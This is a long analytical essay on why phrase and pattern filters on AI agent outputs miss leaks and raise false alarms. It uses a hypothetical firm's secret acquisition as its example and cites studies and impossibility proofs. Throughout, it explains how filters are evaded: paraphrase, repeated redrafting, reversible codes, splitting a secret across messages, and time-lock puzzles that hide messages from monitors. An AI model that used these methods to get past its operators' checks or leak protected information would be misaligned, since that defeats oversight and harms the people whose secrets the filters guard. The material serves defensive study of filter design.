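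The test imitates a developer who gets help with a fault by sharing a screen that also shows passwords, access keys or customer records the assistant doesn't need. Negi and Beshane filled such screens with invented secrets and displayed them in a real browser, in different colours and text sizes and with or without compression. A text-recognition program then turned each picture back into text. They wrote new rules using 120 screens of five types, then scored them once, without changing them further, on 480 new screens, including 180 from three new types.

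The 480 screens contained 1,560 secrets and personal details. Text recognition garbled 592 of these beyond recovery, which left 968 for the filters to catch. An item counted as neutralised if a separate program could no longer recover it from the filtered text. Negi and Beshane ran two existing tools on the same text: Presidio, Microsoft's tool for finding personal data, and gitleaks, which searches code for passwords and keys.

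| Filter | Items neutralised | Rate on the three new screen types | Harmless task details kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerceptFence | 889 of 968 (91.8%) | 97.4% | 93.2% |
| Presidio | 562 of 968 (58.1%) | 45.9% | 82.2% |
| gitleaks | 173 of 968 (17.9%) | 9.0% | 100% |

The comparison favours PerceptFence, because the other two tools cover only part of the material. Gitleaks ignores personal data by design, but it caught every Slack access key. PerceptFence neutralised 49% of people's names, compared with 73% for Presidio. Names have no fixed format, and Presidio uses a trained language model to find them.

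PerceptFence also missed nine of the 26 private keys, which are long secret strings that let a computer prove its identity. A private key normally starts with a line of capital letters between two rows of hyphens, and the rule required both the hyphens and the words. The text-recognition program had turned the hyphens into long dashes, so the rule no longer matched the line, though any reader would still have recognised it. An extra normalisation step to turn every dash into a hyphen would probably have caught all nine. Negi and Beshane had frozen the rules before the test, so they reported the misses and left the rule unchanged.

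The same rules also removed details the developer needed. On the three new screen types, they kept only 76.3% of the harmless task details. One screen showed the name of a stored database login, "payments-db", after the word "secret", and PerceptFence treated the name as a password all 50 times. It also treated a server address as an email address all 45 times because the address contained an @ sign. An engineer who asked the assistant about that server would have got no useful answer.

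Deliberate disguise makes a much larger difference than imperfect text recognition. When Negi and Beshane changed the form of both the secrets and the planted instructions in 2,400 short texts, the same version of PerceptFence neutralised 42% of them. Even the 92% is probably too high for a real workplace, because the same two people wrote the screens, the rules and the scoring program.

### Words with innocent uses

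In 1996, AOL's profanity filter stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts, because the town's name contains an obscene word. Whole-word matching prevents that mistake, but it still blocks innocent uses of a banned word.

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had this problem in 2021. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that it contained a hashed list of 1,170 words that it would not respond to or produce. According to NYU Tandon's *Banned*, the list included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist" as well as offensive terms. A programmer writing a menu of countries needs the word "Israel". Dolan-Gavitt called the method "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries were there to avoid embarrassment rather than to shield users from offensive text.

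Users later complained of similar stops. In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a bug report on GitHub's forum, a programmer wrote that Copilot stopped completing code that contained "gender" or "sex". Another user, who worked in the fashion industry, needed both age and gender to describe customers. In a further comment, a user reported that the problem remained, but the comments are undated and it is unclear whether GitHub has since changed the list.

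Lists like this are easy to reuse, and they can end up being used for purposes they weren't written for. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) traces one that began as a way to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. Researchers later used it to remove every page containing a listed word from C4, a large collection of web text for training language models. The list included "sex", so a page of health advice that used the word would have been removed too. Blocking a suggestion barely affects a user, whereas deleting a page removes everything else on it. Exact matching can also wrongly stop news reports. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) collects news sentences that contain commonly listed words, including one about a man who reportedly called a woman a "terrorist" when they first met.

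More careful selection helps, but even a list that catches nearly everything can be wrong about half the texts it flags. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a list of 6,178 scientific terms for finding texts about biological threats in a model's training data. Its makers used a language model to pick terms that were unlikely to appear in general text, checked each term again, and dropped those that were too common in ordinary biology papers. The list found about 98% of these texts, but only 58% of the texts it flagged in one evaluation, and 44% in another, were about biological threats. This may be acceptable for training data, where a false alarm loses one document among millions. Norbridge couldn't run its office if half the emails its filter stopped were legitimate ones that somebody was waiting for.

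The obvious way to reduce false alarms is to remove the phrases that cause the most. *EGS* (2026), which describes a safety system for educational chatbots, found that "hate speech", "commit crimes" and "having sex" scored as high-risk phrases but also occurred in legitimate questions about law, civics and health. A pupil might ask how hate speech differs from free speech. After expert review, the developers removed such phrases from their list or gave them less weight. A harmful message is now more likely to get through if those are the only high-risk phrases it contains.

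### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT failed on the name "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that typing the name anywhere in a message ended the chat, as did typing the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, quotes Zittrain, its director, as saying that ChatGPT also failed on a question "for which my name is the answer", so the user didn't have to type the name.

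Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists three more such names, Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza, and attributes the stops to a fixed filter on the model's output. The filter didn't affect developers who used OpenAI's models through the API, so the models themselves could still produce the names.

The filter may have started with Hood, an Australian mayor who threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery. He was actually the whistleblower. In April 2023, OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. A list of names does this poorly because it stops the true sentence "Brian Hood exposed the bribery" as well as the false one "Brian Hood went to prison for bribery". Turley had also complained publicly about an invented scandal, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* connects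 Scorza's name to a request to delete his data under European privacy law. The article found no clear reason for Faber or Zittrain.

It is also unclear which David Mayer, if any, the filter was supposed to protect. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024) discusses two candidates: David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, who denied asking for a block, and a historian whom officials had once confused with a terrorist who used the name as an alias. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

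The filter affected everyone with the name. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* mentions a user who entered "David Mayer" as their own name in ChatGPT, which then refused to acknowledge it. Ars Technica pointed out that a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. People could also trigger the filter on purpose. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that a picture with the name in faint letters was enough to end a session, and the user might never find out why. Anyone who knows an entry on a filter's list can stop an agent's work this way, which is another reason to keep the list secret.

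OpenAI had unblocked "David Mayer" by 3 December 2024. *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* (Cuthbertson, 2024) reported a day later that other names still caused the error, and it is unclear whether they do now. OpenAI currently accepts requests to keep personal information out of ChatGPT's answers. According to its page *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, staff check the person's identity and weigh privacy against the public interest in each case. That is a more careful way to decide whose information to remove, but the page doesn't explain how OpenAI removes the information or what happens to other people with the same name.

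### Why a string can't identify a person or a meaning

The historian, the pupil and the user have the same 11-character name, counting the space, so a phrase filter has to treat all three alike. Telling them apart requires the rest of the message or facts outside it, such as who is writing to whom. Words with several meanings cause the same problem. "Liberal" can describe a politician or a generous helping of butter, and a filter that lists the word will stop both uses.

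An operator can make an entry more specific, for example by blocking "David Mayer" only when "historian" appears in the same sentence. The pupil's name would then pass, but so would a sentence that calls the historian "David Mayer, who wrote about the theatre". Some messages, such as "David Mayer will arrive at noon", don't show which David Mayer is meant.

Norbridge faces the same choice with its own list. The single word "Calder" would have caught the second email to the software vendor, which the entry "acquire Calder" missed. But Calder is also a surname and a river near Leeds, and Calder the company sells pumps that Norbridge may have good reason to order. The shorter entry would stop emails about any of these, and it would still miss a message about "the pump maker in Leeds".

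## Paraphrase: how the same content gets through

Norbridge's policy is that no outsider may learn about the Calder deal before the firm announces it, but its filter only flags texts that contain a listed phrase. It misses texts that reveal the deal to the recipient in other words, and it raises false alarms on texts that contain a listed phrase without revealing the deal. Aho and Corasick proved that the search for listed phrases makes no errors, but their proof doesn't show that the texts containing those phrases are close to the same set as the texts that reveal the deal.

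Whether a different wording conveys the same content depends on what the reader already knows. Suppose Norbridge is secretly buying Calder, a pump company, under the code name Heron. A Norbridge director would fully understand "Heron closes on the 3rd", but a software vendor would learn almost nothing from it. "We're buying the pump people" might be enough to reveal the deal to a vendor that also supplies Calder. Norbridge therefore can't list every paraphrase of its secret without knowing what every recipient already knows.

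### How many wordings there are

The sentence "Norbridge will acquire Calder in March" has six words. Suppose each word could be expressed in five interchangeable ways, for example "we" for "Norbridge", "buy" for "acquire" or "the pump maker" for "Calder". That makes 5⁶, or 15,625, wordings before any change in word order.

Norbridge can block all 15,625 wordings with 25 entries, because an entry blocks every sentence that contains it. "Acquire Calder" fixes two of the positions and leaves four free, so it covers 5⁴, or 625, of the wordings (4%). The other 24 pairings of the five verbs with the five names would cover the rest. This longer list works well as long as the writer changes only the vocabulary. But "Calder will join Norbridge in March", "the acquisition of Calder" and "acquire all of Calder" contain none of the 25 pairs. Listing the five names on their own would catch these sentences,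 but also every routine email about a pump maker.

The number of possible variants grows quickly with the length of a text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage of 50 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model writes one at a time. There are 1,225 ways to choose two positions in the passage and, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about a billion ways to refill them. More than a trillion texts therefore differ from the original in at most two places. Most are nonsense, such as a sentence with "jazz" where "the" should be, but those that make sense are still far too many to list.

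### From a misspelling to a hint

The table arranges eight kinds of miss roughly by their distance from the listed phrase "acquire Calder". None of the example texts contains an entry from Norbridge's list.

| Change | What the agent might write | Would normalisation help? | Would a longer list help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling or format | "Norbridge will aquire Calder" | with capitals and spacing, but not with typing errors | only for common misspellings |
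| Inflection | "Norbridge is acquiring Calder" | yes, if it reduces words to their stems | yes, with a few forms of each verb |
| Synonym | "Norbridge is buying Calder" | no | partly |
| Translation | "Norbridge rachète Calder" | no | partly, with a new list for each language |
| Description without names | "We're buying a pump maker in Leeds" | no | hardly, because the words are ordinary |
| Summary | "A $40 million takeover closes in March" | no | hardly |
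| Inference | "From 3 March we'll have sixty more staff, all in Leeds" | no | no |
| Several messages | "We're buying a pump maker" in one email, "Please quote for sixty users in Leeds" in the next | no | no |

Normalisation works best on numbers. *PrivDrift* (2026), a test of whether chatbots leak users' secrets, deletes everything except the digits from both the secret and the reply before comparing them, so spaces and hyphens in a card number make no difference. With a four-digit PIN, the same step would cause false alarms because it joins unrelated numbers. For example, "Room 53, 17 desks" would match the PIN 5317. If a reply doesn't match, *PrivDrift* uses a language model to check it for partial disclosures, hints and unusual formats.

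A filter can handle inflection with a stemmer, a program that cuts words down to a common beginning. It turns "acquire", "acquires" and "acquiring" into "acquir", so one entry covers all three. The noun "acquisition" has a different stem and needs its own entry.

If an agent uses synonyms or translates the text but keeps the name "Calder", the filter can still match the name. If the agent drops the name too, only ordinary words remain. Agents often do this without intending to evade a filter. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) points out that an agent delegating work to another agent typically retells the task in its own words, so a private fact may arrive as a paraphrase.

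Summaries can also retain a secret but lose the instruction to protect it. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied the summaries that one agent writes for the next, in 36 office and medical scenarios with no attacker. They scored how well restrictions such as "for the scheduler only" survived, from 0 (all lost) to 1 (all intact). The score was about 0.80 with no length limit and 0.57 with a limit of 25 words, while the facts needed for the task survived almost completely in both cases. When the next agent received the sensitive fact with a vague caution such as "use discretion", it revealed the fact in 73% of cases with GPT-5-mini and 50% with DeepSeek-R1-32B. With an explicit restriction, the rate was below 15%. Removing exact strings solved only part of the problem. At Norbridge, a short summary of the deal file might include the price and the date but not say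 that the deal is secret, and an agent that had seen only the summary would have no reason to be careful.

Leaks by inference or across several messages are the hardest to block, since no single text contains the secret. They may also be rare. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran 485 scenarios on teams of agents and checked whether anyone could work out a protected fact from texts that didn't disclose it. They tested 2,954 single channels, 3,195 pairs of channels and 172,949 pairs of agents who might pool what they had seen. A language model flagged 550 possible cases, and manual checks rejected all of them. In 60 of these, one agent already had the fact word for word.

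This result is only partly reassuring. Some of the protected facts, such as account numbers, can't be deduced from context, and the scenarios weren't designed so that pieces of information could be combined. Ogundoyin and Ikram also cite work by Patil and colleagues in which harmless answers from several agents combined to reveal a private attribute. Asking the agents to reason first blocked only 31% to 39% of these reconstructions. The Calder deal is more like an attribute than an account number, because a vendor who learns that Norbridge is buying a pump maker in Leeds can probably find the company's name with a search engine.

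### Near-copies from a perfect filter

*Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes MemFree, a filter designed to stop models from reciting their training data, which can include private details and copyrighted text. MemFree's list consists of ten-token sequences from the training data and is far longer than any a firm would write. Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a listed sequence. If so, it sets the token's probability to zero, and the model has to choose another. The list is stored in a Bloom filter, which lets no listed sequence through.

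Ippolito and colleagues tested MemFree on GPT-Neo, a family of models whose 825 gigabytes of training text are public. They listed every ten-token sequence that occurred at least ten times in that text. They gave the models 50 tokens from a training document and let them write the next 50. The largest model reproduced the original continuation exactly for more than 12,000 documents without MemFree and for four with it. Those four were too rare in the training data to be on the list.

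MemFree worked as intended, yet some outputs were still recognisably the original text. The model produced a misspelling, different punctuation or "&" in place of "and", then resumed copying the original. Most outputs needed fewer than five changed tokens out of 50 to pass the filter. The prompts were just the openings of documents, with no request for a disguised copy. The near-copies arose because when MemFree removed the model's most likely token, the next most likely one was often a trivial variant. MemFree still made outputs less similar to the originals, on average, than they were with no filter.

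To count near-copies, Ippolito and colleagues used BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many sequences of one to four words two texts share, and treated anything above 0.75 as a copy. One passage that scored 0.79 was missing a single word and a pair of quotation marks and had a few other small changes. By this standard, the models had memorised up to twice as many passages as a count of exact copies suggested, even with no filter running. The researchers warn that the threshold is rough, so the count may be too high or too low.

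The undercount persists with newer models. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data. It reproduced 0.61% exactly and 1.62% with at most five token edits, so exact matching would have missed more than 60% of the copies. The rates were near zero for articles written after the model's training, which suggests that the near-copies came from memory rather than chance.

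In another test, on *The Great Gatsby*, the number of passages that showed up only as near-copies rose from 76 with the smallest Llama 2 model to 1,606 with the largest. For 1,289 of those, the measured probability of an exact copy was zero. In one of these passages, the usual difference was a space after a dash, which normalisation would have removed. Others varied in spelling or syntax.

All of this concerns models reciting memorised text, which is the easiest case for exact matching. An agent that mentions the Calder deal in an email is writing a new sentence, which need not reuse the deal file's wording.

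### Copilot's filter for public code

Ippolito and colleagues also tested a commercial filter of this kind. GitHub's Copilot had, besides its list of banned words, an optional filter to stop it suggesting other people's code. According to GitHub's description at the time, the filter compared about 150 characters of each suggestion and its surrounding code with public code on GitHub, ignoring differences in spacing. It hid the suggestion if it found a match or near match.

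The researchers turned the filter on and asked Copilot to complete a well-known function from the video game Quake. Copilot stopped, as intended. They then changed the style of the code in the prompt, but not what the code did. Copilot followed the new style, and the filter let the rest of the function through. Such changes happen in ordinary programming, for example when a team has its own naming conventions, so a user could get past the filter by accident.

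In some cases Copilot produced near-copies even when the prompt was unaltered public code. The suggestions differed from the originals in capitalisation, spacing and small mistakes. The spacing differences surprised the researchers, since the filter was supposed to ignore spacing, and they guessed that it treated tabs and spaces differently. They sent their results to GitHub and OpenAI before publishing. GitHub said in 2022 that it would keep developing the filter, so these details may no longer apply. But any filter that compares characters would have the same difficulty with changes that don't affect what the code does.

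### Reworded requests

Companies also use phrase filters to refuse incoming requests that try to misuse a model. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) measured how rewording affects one such filter, which had eight patterns for well-known attack phrases. Maiorano had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write five paraphrases of each of 60 attack requests, then sent all 300 paraphrases to the filter.

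| Type of request | Originals blocked | Paraphrases blocked | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to override the model's rules | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 15 points |
| Attempts to extract its hidden instructions | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 40 (0%) | 25 points |

The filter had no patterns for the other 32 requests and blocked none of them in either form.

The sample is small. With two of eight original requests blocked, the true block rate for them could be anywhere between 7% and 59%. The drop was also partly built into the test, because Maiorano told Gemini to avoid the original request's trigger words, which are what such a filter searches for. The first column may be more informative, since it shows that even the original wordings got past the filter at least three times in four.

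Maiorano's targets were mostly tiny programs that imitated a chatbot, but a version with a real Gemini model behind the same filter gave the same block rates. Maiorano checked only 15 of the 300 paraphrases by hand to see whether they still asked for the same thing. Any that had become harmless would make the drop in block rates look larger than it was. The test covered requests, so it shows how easily a model can reword an attack, but not how often an agent rewords a secret in its output.

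### How many leaks exact matching misses

A study of agent outputs found that exact matching misses a much smaller share of leaks than the tests on training data would suggest. In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked several small agent systems and labelled 200 of the outputs by hand. Of these, 100 disclosed something sensitive. An exact-match program had already found the secret in 88 of them. The other 12 disclosed useful information without an exact match, so counting only exact matches would have missed 12% of the leaks.

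Neither number transfers directly to a phrase filter. The attackers' prompts often asked for the "exact" or "verbatim" text, which makes exact copies more likely. But the program counted a match only if the output contained a complete item, such as a whole sentence with a code in it. Huang and colleagues print only one of the 12 examples, in which the agent gave the code but left out the rest of the sentence. That leak wasn't a paraphrase, and a phrase filter that listed the code would have caught it. The study doesn't report how many of the other 11 were paraphrases.

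The 12% is also hard to reconcile with El Yagoubi and colleagues' test, in which canaries and format patterns together missed 82% of the leaks. The main difference is probably that Huang and colleagues searched for the actual secrets. A filter with a list of the leaked facts would presumably have caught some of the 82% too.

Ogundoyin and Ikram's results fit this explanation. They tracked one known fact in each scenario, and exact or format-based matching found it in 70,280 of 122,220 checks. Another 36,568 checks needed a language model to judge the meaning. People labelled 299 such unclear cases, sampled from a smaller set of runs, and found only 32 leaks. Exact or format-based matching seems to have found most of the disclosures, though the test software itself had put the fact into some channels, where it stayed unchanged.

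A firm that can list its actual secrets should therefore expect to catch many more leaks than one that relies on canaries and formats. Norbridge can list its passwords but not the secrets of the Calder deal, so the low miss rates don't apply to the deal.

### What happens when the agent tries again

A filter that lets the agent redraft after each match can let through more leaks than one that only blocks. Suppose the Norbridge agent is writing to the software vendor, and 60% of its possible drafts contain "acquire Calder", 30% reveal the deal in other words and 10% leave it out. If the agent gives up whenever its first draft is blocked, the vendor learns of the deal 30% of the time. If the agent writes a new draft after each block, that chance rises with the number of drafts it may write.

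| Drafts allowed | Deal revealed | Safe email sent | Nothing sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| 2 | 48% | 16% | 36% |
| 3 | 58.8% | 19.6% | 21.6% |
| No limit | 75% | 25% | 0% |

In general, if a is the share of drafts that the filter blocks and b the share that leak in other words, the chance of a leak after up to n drafts is

b × (1 − aⁿ)/(1 − a).

With no limit on drafts, this becomes b/(1 − a). The filter doesn't change the ratio of rewordings to safe drafts, which is three to one here. Each retry gives the agent another chance to send one or the other. Retries add more when the agent's drafts use the listed phrase more often.

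The calculation assumes that each draft is independent of the last, but real agents learn from a refusal. Whether this makes the filter more or less effective depends largely on the information in the refusal. An agent could take "Blocked: contains 'acquire Calder'" as a request to change two words. "Blocked: do not mention the acquisition" gives a well-meaning agent a reason to leave the subject out, which should raise the share of safe drafts. A phrase filter can produce the second message only if someone has written down what each phrase on its list is meant to protect.

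An agent that is trying to leak information can eventually succeed by blind guessing, without learning from refusals. If each attempt has a chance p of getting through, the chance of at least one success in M attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ. If p is 1%, that chance is 3% after three attempts, 18% after 20 and 95% after about 300. A limit on attempts, like the one in Claude Code, is therefore more effective against a persistent agent than adding a few phrases to the filter.

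Ippolito and colleagues call repeated generation "retroactive censoring" and point out that a model that is nearly certain to produce the forbidden text may never produce anything that passes the filter. Retries also don't always increase leakage. When Huang and colleagues allowed a second retry, with no phrase filter, the share of attacks that extracted everything rose from 21% to 36% in one setup and fell from 100% to 81% in another.

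Rewriting an answer can reduce leaks if the rewrite targets its meaning. *Beyond Refusal* (2026) tested having a model edit its own answer to remove sensitive content. Across 13 models, the average leak rate fell from 78% to 51%, and the answers' usefulness dropped by about a tenth. GPT-OSS-20B's leak rate fell from 97% to 38%. Since about half the answers still leaked after a rewrite meant to prevent it, a redraft that only has to avoid two words is unlikely to do as well.

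### When rewording removes the harm

A defender of phrase filters could reply that sometimes the operator only wants the wording changed. If the agent swears at a customer and the filter makes it try again, "This is the third time you've asked" is a good result because the problem was the swearing, even though the customer can still tell that the agent is complaining. The same applies to a competitor's registered slogan, or to a phrase such as "guaranteed returns" that a bank's lawyers have banned from advertisements, provided the new wording doesn't make the same promise.

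The reply is also partly right about copied text. Copyright generally protects how an author expresses an idea, not the idea itself, so a fresh explanation of how a function works is normally lawful where a copy of its code might not be. But changing the spacing in copied code doesn't make it a fresh explanation, and Cooper and colleagues treat near-verbatim copies as posing similar copyright and privacy risks to exact ones.

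Ogundoyin and Ikram sort private facts by what a program can safely do to them. It can replace an account number with a fake one in the same format, and a name with a pseudonym. A diagnosis or a legal strategy is sensitive because of its meaning, so rewording it helps only if the new version conveys less. The program has to remove it or rewrite the passage until the meaning is gone.

People often do this. Wang and colleagues give the example of someone who turns down a meeting with "I have a conflict at that time" and doesn't mention the therapy appointment. The colleague learns that the slot is taken, which is all they need. The Norbridge agent could do the same by telling the vendor, "We expect to need sixty more seats this spring." The filter passes that sentence, which would help with the discount and reveal very little, but it also passes "because Norbridge is buying Calder," which reveals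 the acquisition.

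## Whether any text filter can be exact

Norbridge could fix the miss in the email to the software vendor by adding "buying Calder" to its list. It could add another entry after every miss, or replace the list with a more sophisticated filter. Whether any filter could have no misses and no false alarms depends on the rule it has to enforce. Such filters already exist for some rules, but there are proofs that nobody can build one for certain others, even using a language model.

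### Decidable and undecidable questions

A yes-or-no question about texts is decidable if some program, however slow, always finishes and answers it correctly for every text. "Does this text contain 'acquire Calder'?" and "Does every opening bracket have a closing one?" are both decidable.

Some precise questions are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them correctly in every case. The best known is whether a given program will ever stop running, which Alan Turing settled in 1936. Suppose a program H always answered this correctly. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, running forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H answers that it stops, and stops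 if H answers that it runs forever. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. Running a program and waiting doesn't settle the question, because a program that is still going after a year may stop the next day.

### An exact filter needs a decidable rule

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, apply this to filters on a language model's outputs. They call a filter exact if it has no misses and no false alarms, and they assume that the model can produce any text, given the right prompt and random choices. Under that assumption, they prove that a rule has an exact filter if and only if the rule is decidable.

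One half of the proof is simple. If a program can always correctly determine whether an output breaks the rule, the filter can run that program on each output and block those that do.

For the other half, suppose that an exact filter exists. It receives a prompt and an output and always returns a verdict. To find out whether the rule forbids some text w, we can run the model on every combination of prompt and random choices, one after another, until it produces w. This search ends because the model can produce every text. We then give the filter w and the prompt that led to it, and its verdict is correct because the filter is exact. The search and the filter together form a program that decides the rule. No such program exists for an undecidable rule, so no exact filter exists for it either.

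Patching individual errors cannot make a filter for an undecidable rule exact, because every such filter misjudges infinitely many texts. If one made only 500 errors, an engineer could store those texts with the correct verdicts, and the patched filter would be exact, which is impossible. A filter with no misses therefore has infinitely many false alarms, and vice versa. Adding randomness doesn't help either, since the filter will still be wrong at least half the time on some text.

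### Which rules are decidable

| Block any output that … | Can an algorithm decide this? |
|---|---|
| contains "acquire Calder" | yes, by searching for the phrase |
| contains "Calder" without "Valley" straight after it | yes, by a slightly longer search |
| states something false about adding and multiplying whole numbers | no |
| is a program that deletes a file within its first 1,000 steps | yes, by running it for 1,000 steps |
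| is a program that ever deletes a file | no |
| would lead an ideal reader to delete a file | no |

Any finite list of phrases is decidable, and so is any list that uses ordinary regular expressions, which can take some account of neighbouring words. But a phrase filter is exact only for the rule "block these phrases", not for Norbridge's actual rule of keeping the deal from outsiders. Amer and colleagues also prove that no general testing program can determine from a filter's code whether the filter has misses, even when the rule is a phrase list. Guaranteeing that a filter has no misses requires a proof about that particular filter, like the one Aho and Corasick gave for their search.

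Software can enforce a phrase list without error, so a broader claim of impossibility is wrong for phrase lists. In June 2026 the US standards institute, NIST, announced a proof by one of its scientists that no finite set of guardrails, which would include a phrase list, is robust against every hostile prompt. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show that for some forbidden prompts there is a true statement that no checker can verify. The statement is that every program that prints the prompt is longer than a certain length. The gap in the proof is that a filter doesn't need to know this to recognise a forbidden phrase. The announcement's practical advice is to keep looking for new attacks, update the guardrails and limit the damage when an attack succeeds, which is sensible with or without the proof.

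However, no filter can, in general, exactly enforce a rule about what a program does, which affects any agent that writes code. Suppose Norbridge had an exact filter for programs that ever delete a file. For any program, we could write a new one that runs the old one without letting it touch any files, then deletes a file. The new program deletes something only if the old one stops, so the filter could be used to tell whether any program stops. Turing proved that no program can determine that in every case. The same argument works for any rule that depends only on a program's actions, as long as the rule forbids some programs and permits others. A filter can be exact if every program has to finish within a set limit, such as 1,000 steps, because it can run each one in a sealed-off copy of the system and check the result.

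A message can also do harm through its reader. Amer and colleagues consider a reader who exactly carries out any program a message describes, with unlimited time and memory. Whether a message will lead this reader to a harmful action is undecidable, by the same argument as for programs. A sales manager doesn't read email this way, and Amer and colleagues write that their result is "not a theorem about persuasion". They add that an agent doesn't count as such a reader just because it reads documents and can fall for instructions in them.

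The theorem therefore doesn't show that Norbridge's rule is undecidable. The more basic problem is that the rule doesn't define a set of forbidden texts, because the same text can reveal the deal to one recipient and not to another. An algorithm then has no definite question to decide.

### Real outputs have a maximum length

The theorem also assumes a model that can produce texts of any length, but real models have a length limit. Only finitely many texts fit within that limit, so an exact filter always exists in principle, as a complete list of the forbidden ones.

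Judging every possible text to build an exact filter is impractical. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10²²⁵ texts of exactly 50 tokens, the length of a short email. Amer and colleagues prove that for an undecidable rule, no single method can produce the exact filter for every length limit. They add that an exact filter for one particular system might still exist in a compact form that takes little compute. So for a real agent, undecidability leaves open whether anyone can find an exact filter and run it in a reasonable time.

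### If the recipient can decode the text

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) give an argument that works even for texts of limited length. They start from the reasonable principle that if a rule about meaning forbids a text, it also forbids any coded version that the recipient can decode. For example, an encrypted email about the Calder deal reveals the deal to anyone with the key. They then assume that the model can apply any reversible code a user describes, and that the filter doesn't know which codes the recipient can undo. They conclude that the rule has to permit every text or none.

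Suppose the rule permits "Please deliver twelve desks" and forbids "Norbridge is buying Calder". A reversible code can swap these two sentences. The recipient may know that code, so the email about desks could reveal the deal and the filter has to block it. The same reasoning applies to every other permitted text, so a rule that forbids even one text has to forbid them all.

Exact filters can still exist for texts of limited length if a rule is a fixed set of texts, as Amer and colleagues assume. Here, the same email can be harmless when sent to one recipient and a leak when sent to another, and the filter can't distinguish the two cases.

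The weakest step is from "the recipient may know that code" to "the filter has to block it". That step holds only if the filter must catch every code that anybody could have agreed on, however unlikely. Norbridge's furniture supplier has no secret code with the agent, and nobody encodes anything in an honest mistake. A filter that was allowed a tiny risk of missing something could pass the email about desks.

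The premises fit prompt injection much better, because the attacker's instructions can describe a code. But Glukhov and colleagues concede that an attacker usually doesn't know which texts the filter permits, and so can't design a code that turns the secret into one of them. They also noted in 2023 that models might not follow such instructions reliably. *Position*, the version they published in 2024, described GPT-4 as already impressive at encrypting its own outputs. Models have improved a great deal since, so the premise that they can follow such instructions has become more realistic.

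The proof covers only filters that see just the output. A filter that also reads everything the agent has read might find the description of the code there, but it would still have to work out what those instructions do, which can be as hard as working out what a program does.

### When permitted pieces add up to a forbidden whole

Even a filter that classifies every message correctly can fail to protect a secret. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Each function in such a program can be harmless by itself. A user could request the functions in separate conversations, where the filter would permit each one, and then assemble the program without the filter ever checking the whole.

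They argue that this is unavoidable, because any forbidden text consists of smaller parts, down to single letters, and a model that couldn't output letters would be useless. Even if a filter permits only two messages, each message sent can convey one yes-or-no answer, and enough of those can spell out anything. For example, "Norbridge is buying Calder" has 26 characters, which a computer would normally store as 208 ones and zeros, so 208 such messages could carry it.

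But the pieces are useful only to someone who knows how to put them together, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. A user learns nothing from a model that outputs letters of the alphabet, because arranging them into the secret requires already knowing it. The danger is greatest when each piece is informative by itself, as with separate emails about a pump maker and Leeds. Norbridge could reduce it by checking each new email together with everything the agent has already sent to the same address, but that wouldn't help if two suppliers shared the emails they received. Sending 208 nearly identical messages to one address would be easy to notice, except by a filter that checks only the latest one.

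### Exact but too slow

A filter can also be exact in principle but too slow to use. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this can happen if time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve.

In a small example of a time-lock puzzle, the maker multiplies two prime numbers, 7 and 11, to get 77. The puzzle is to start from 2 and square it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. Squaring ten times is the same as raising 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Because the maker knows the two primes, they can replace that power with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. With enormous primes and billions of squarings, the maker still finishes quickly.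 Ball and colleagues assume, without proof, that everyone else has to do the squarings one after another and that extra computers don't speed this up. Relying on an unproven assumption like this is normal in cryptography.

A language model chooses its words partly at random. Ball and colleagues show that for any model there could be a second one that takes its random numbers from a puzzle with a harmful message hidden inside. Until someone solves the puzzle, it looks like random numbers, so the second model's outputs look just like the first model's harmless ones. No efficient filter can tell them apart, even with more computing time than the model. A filter with practically unlimited time could recover the random numbers from the text, solve the puzzle and read the message.

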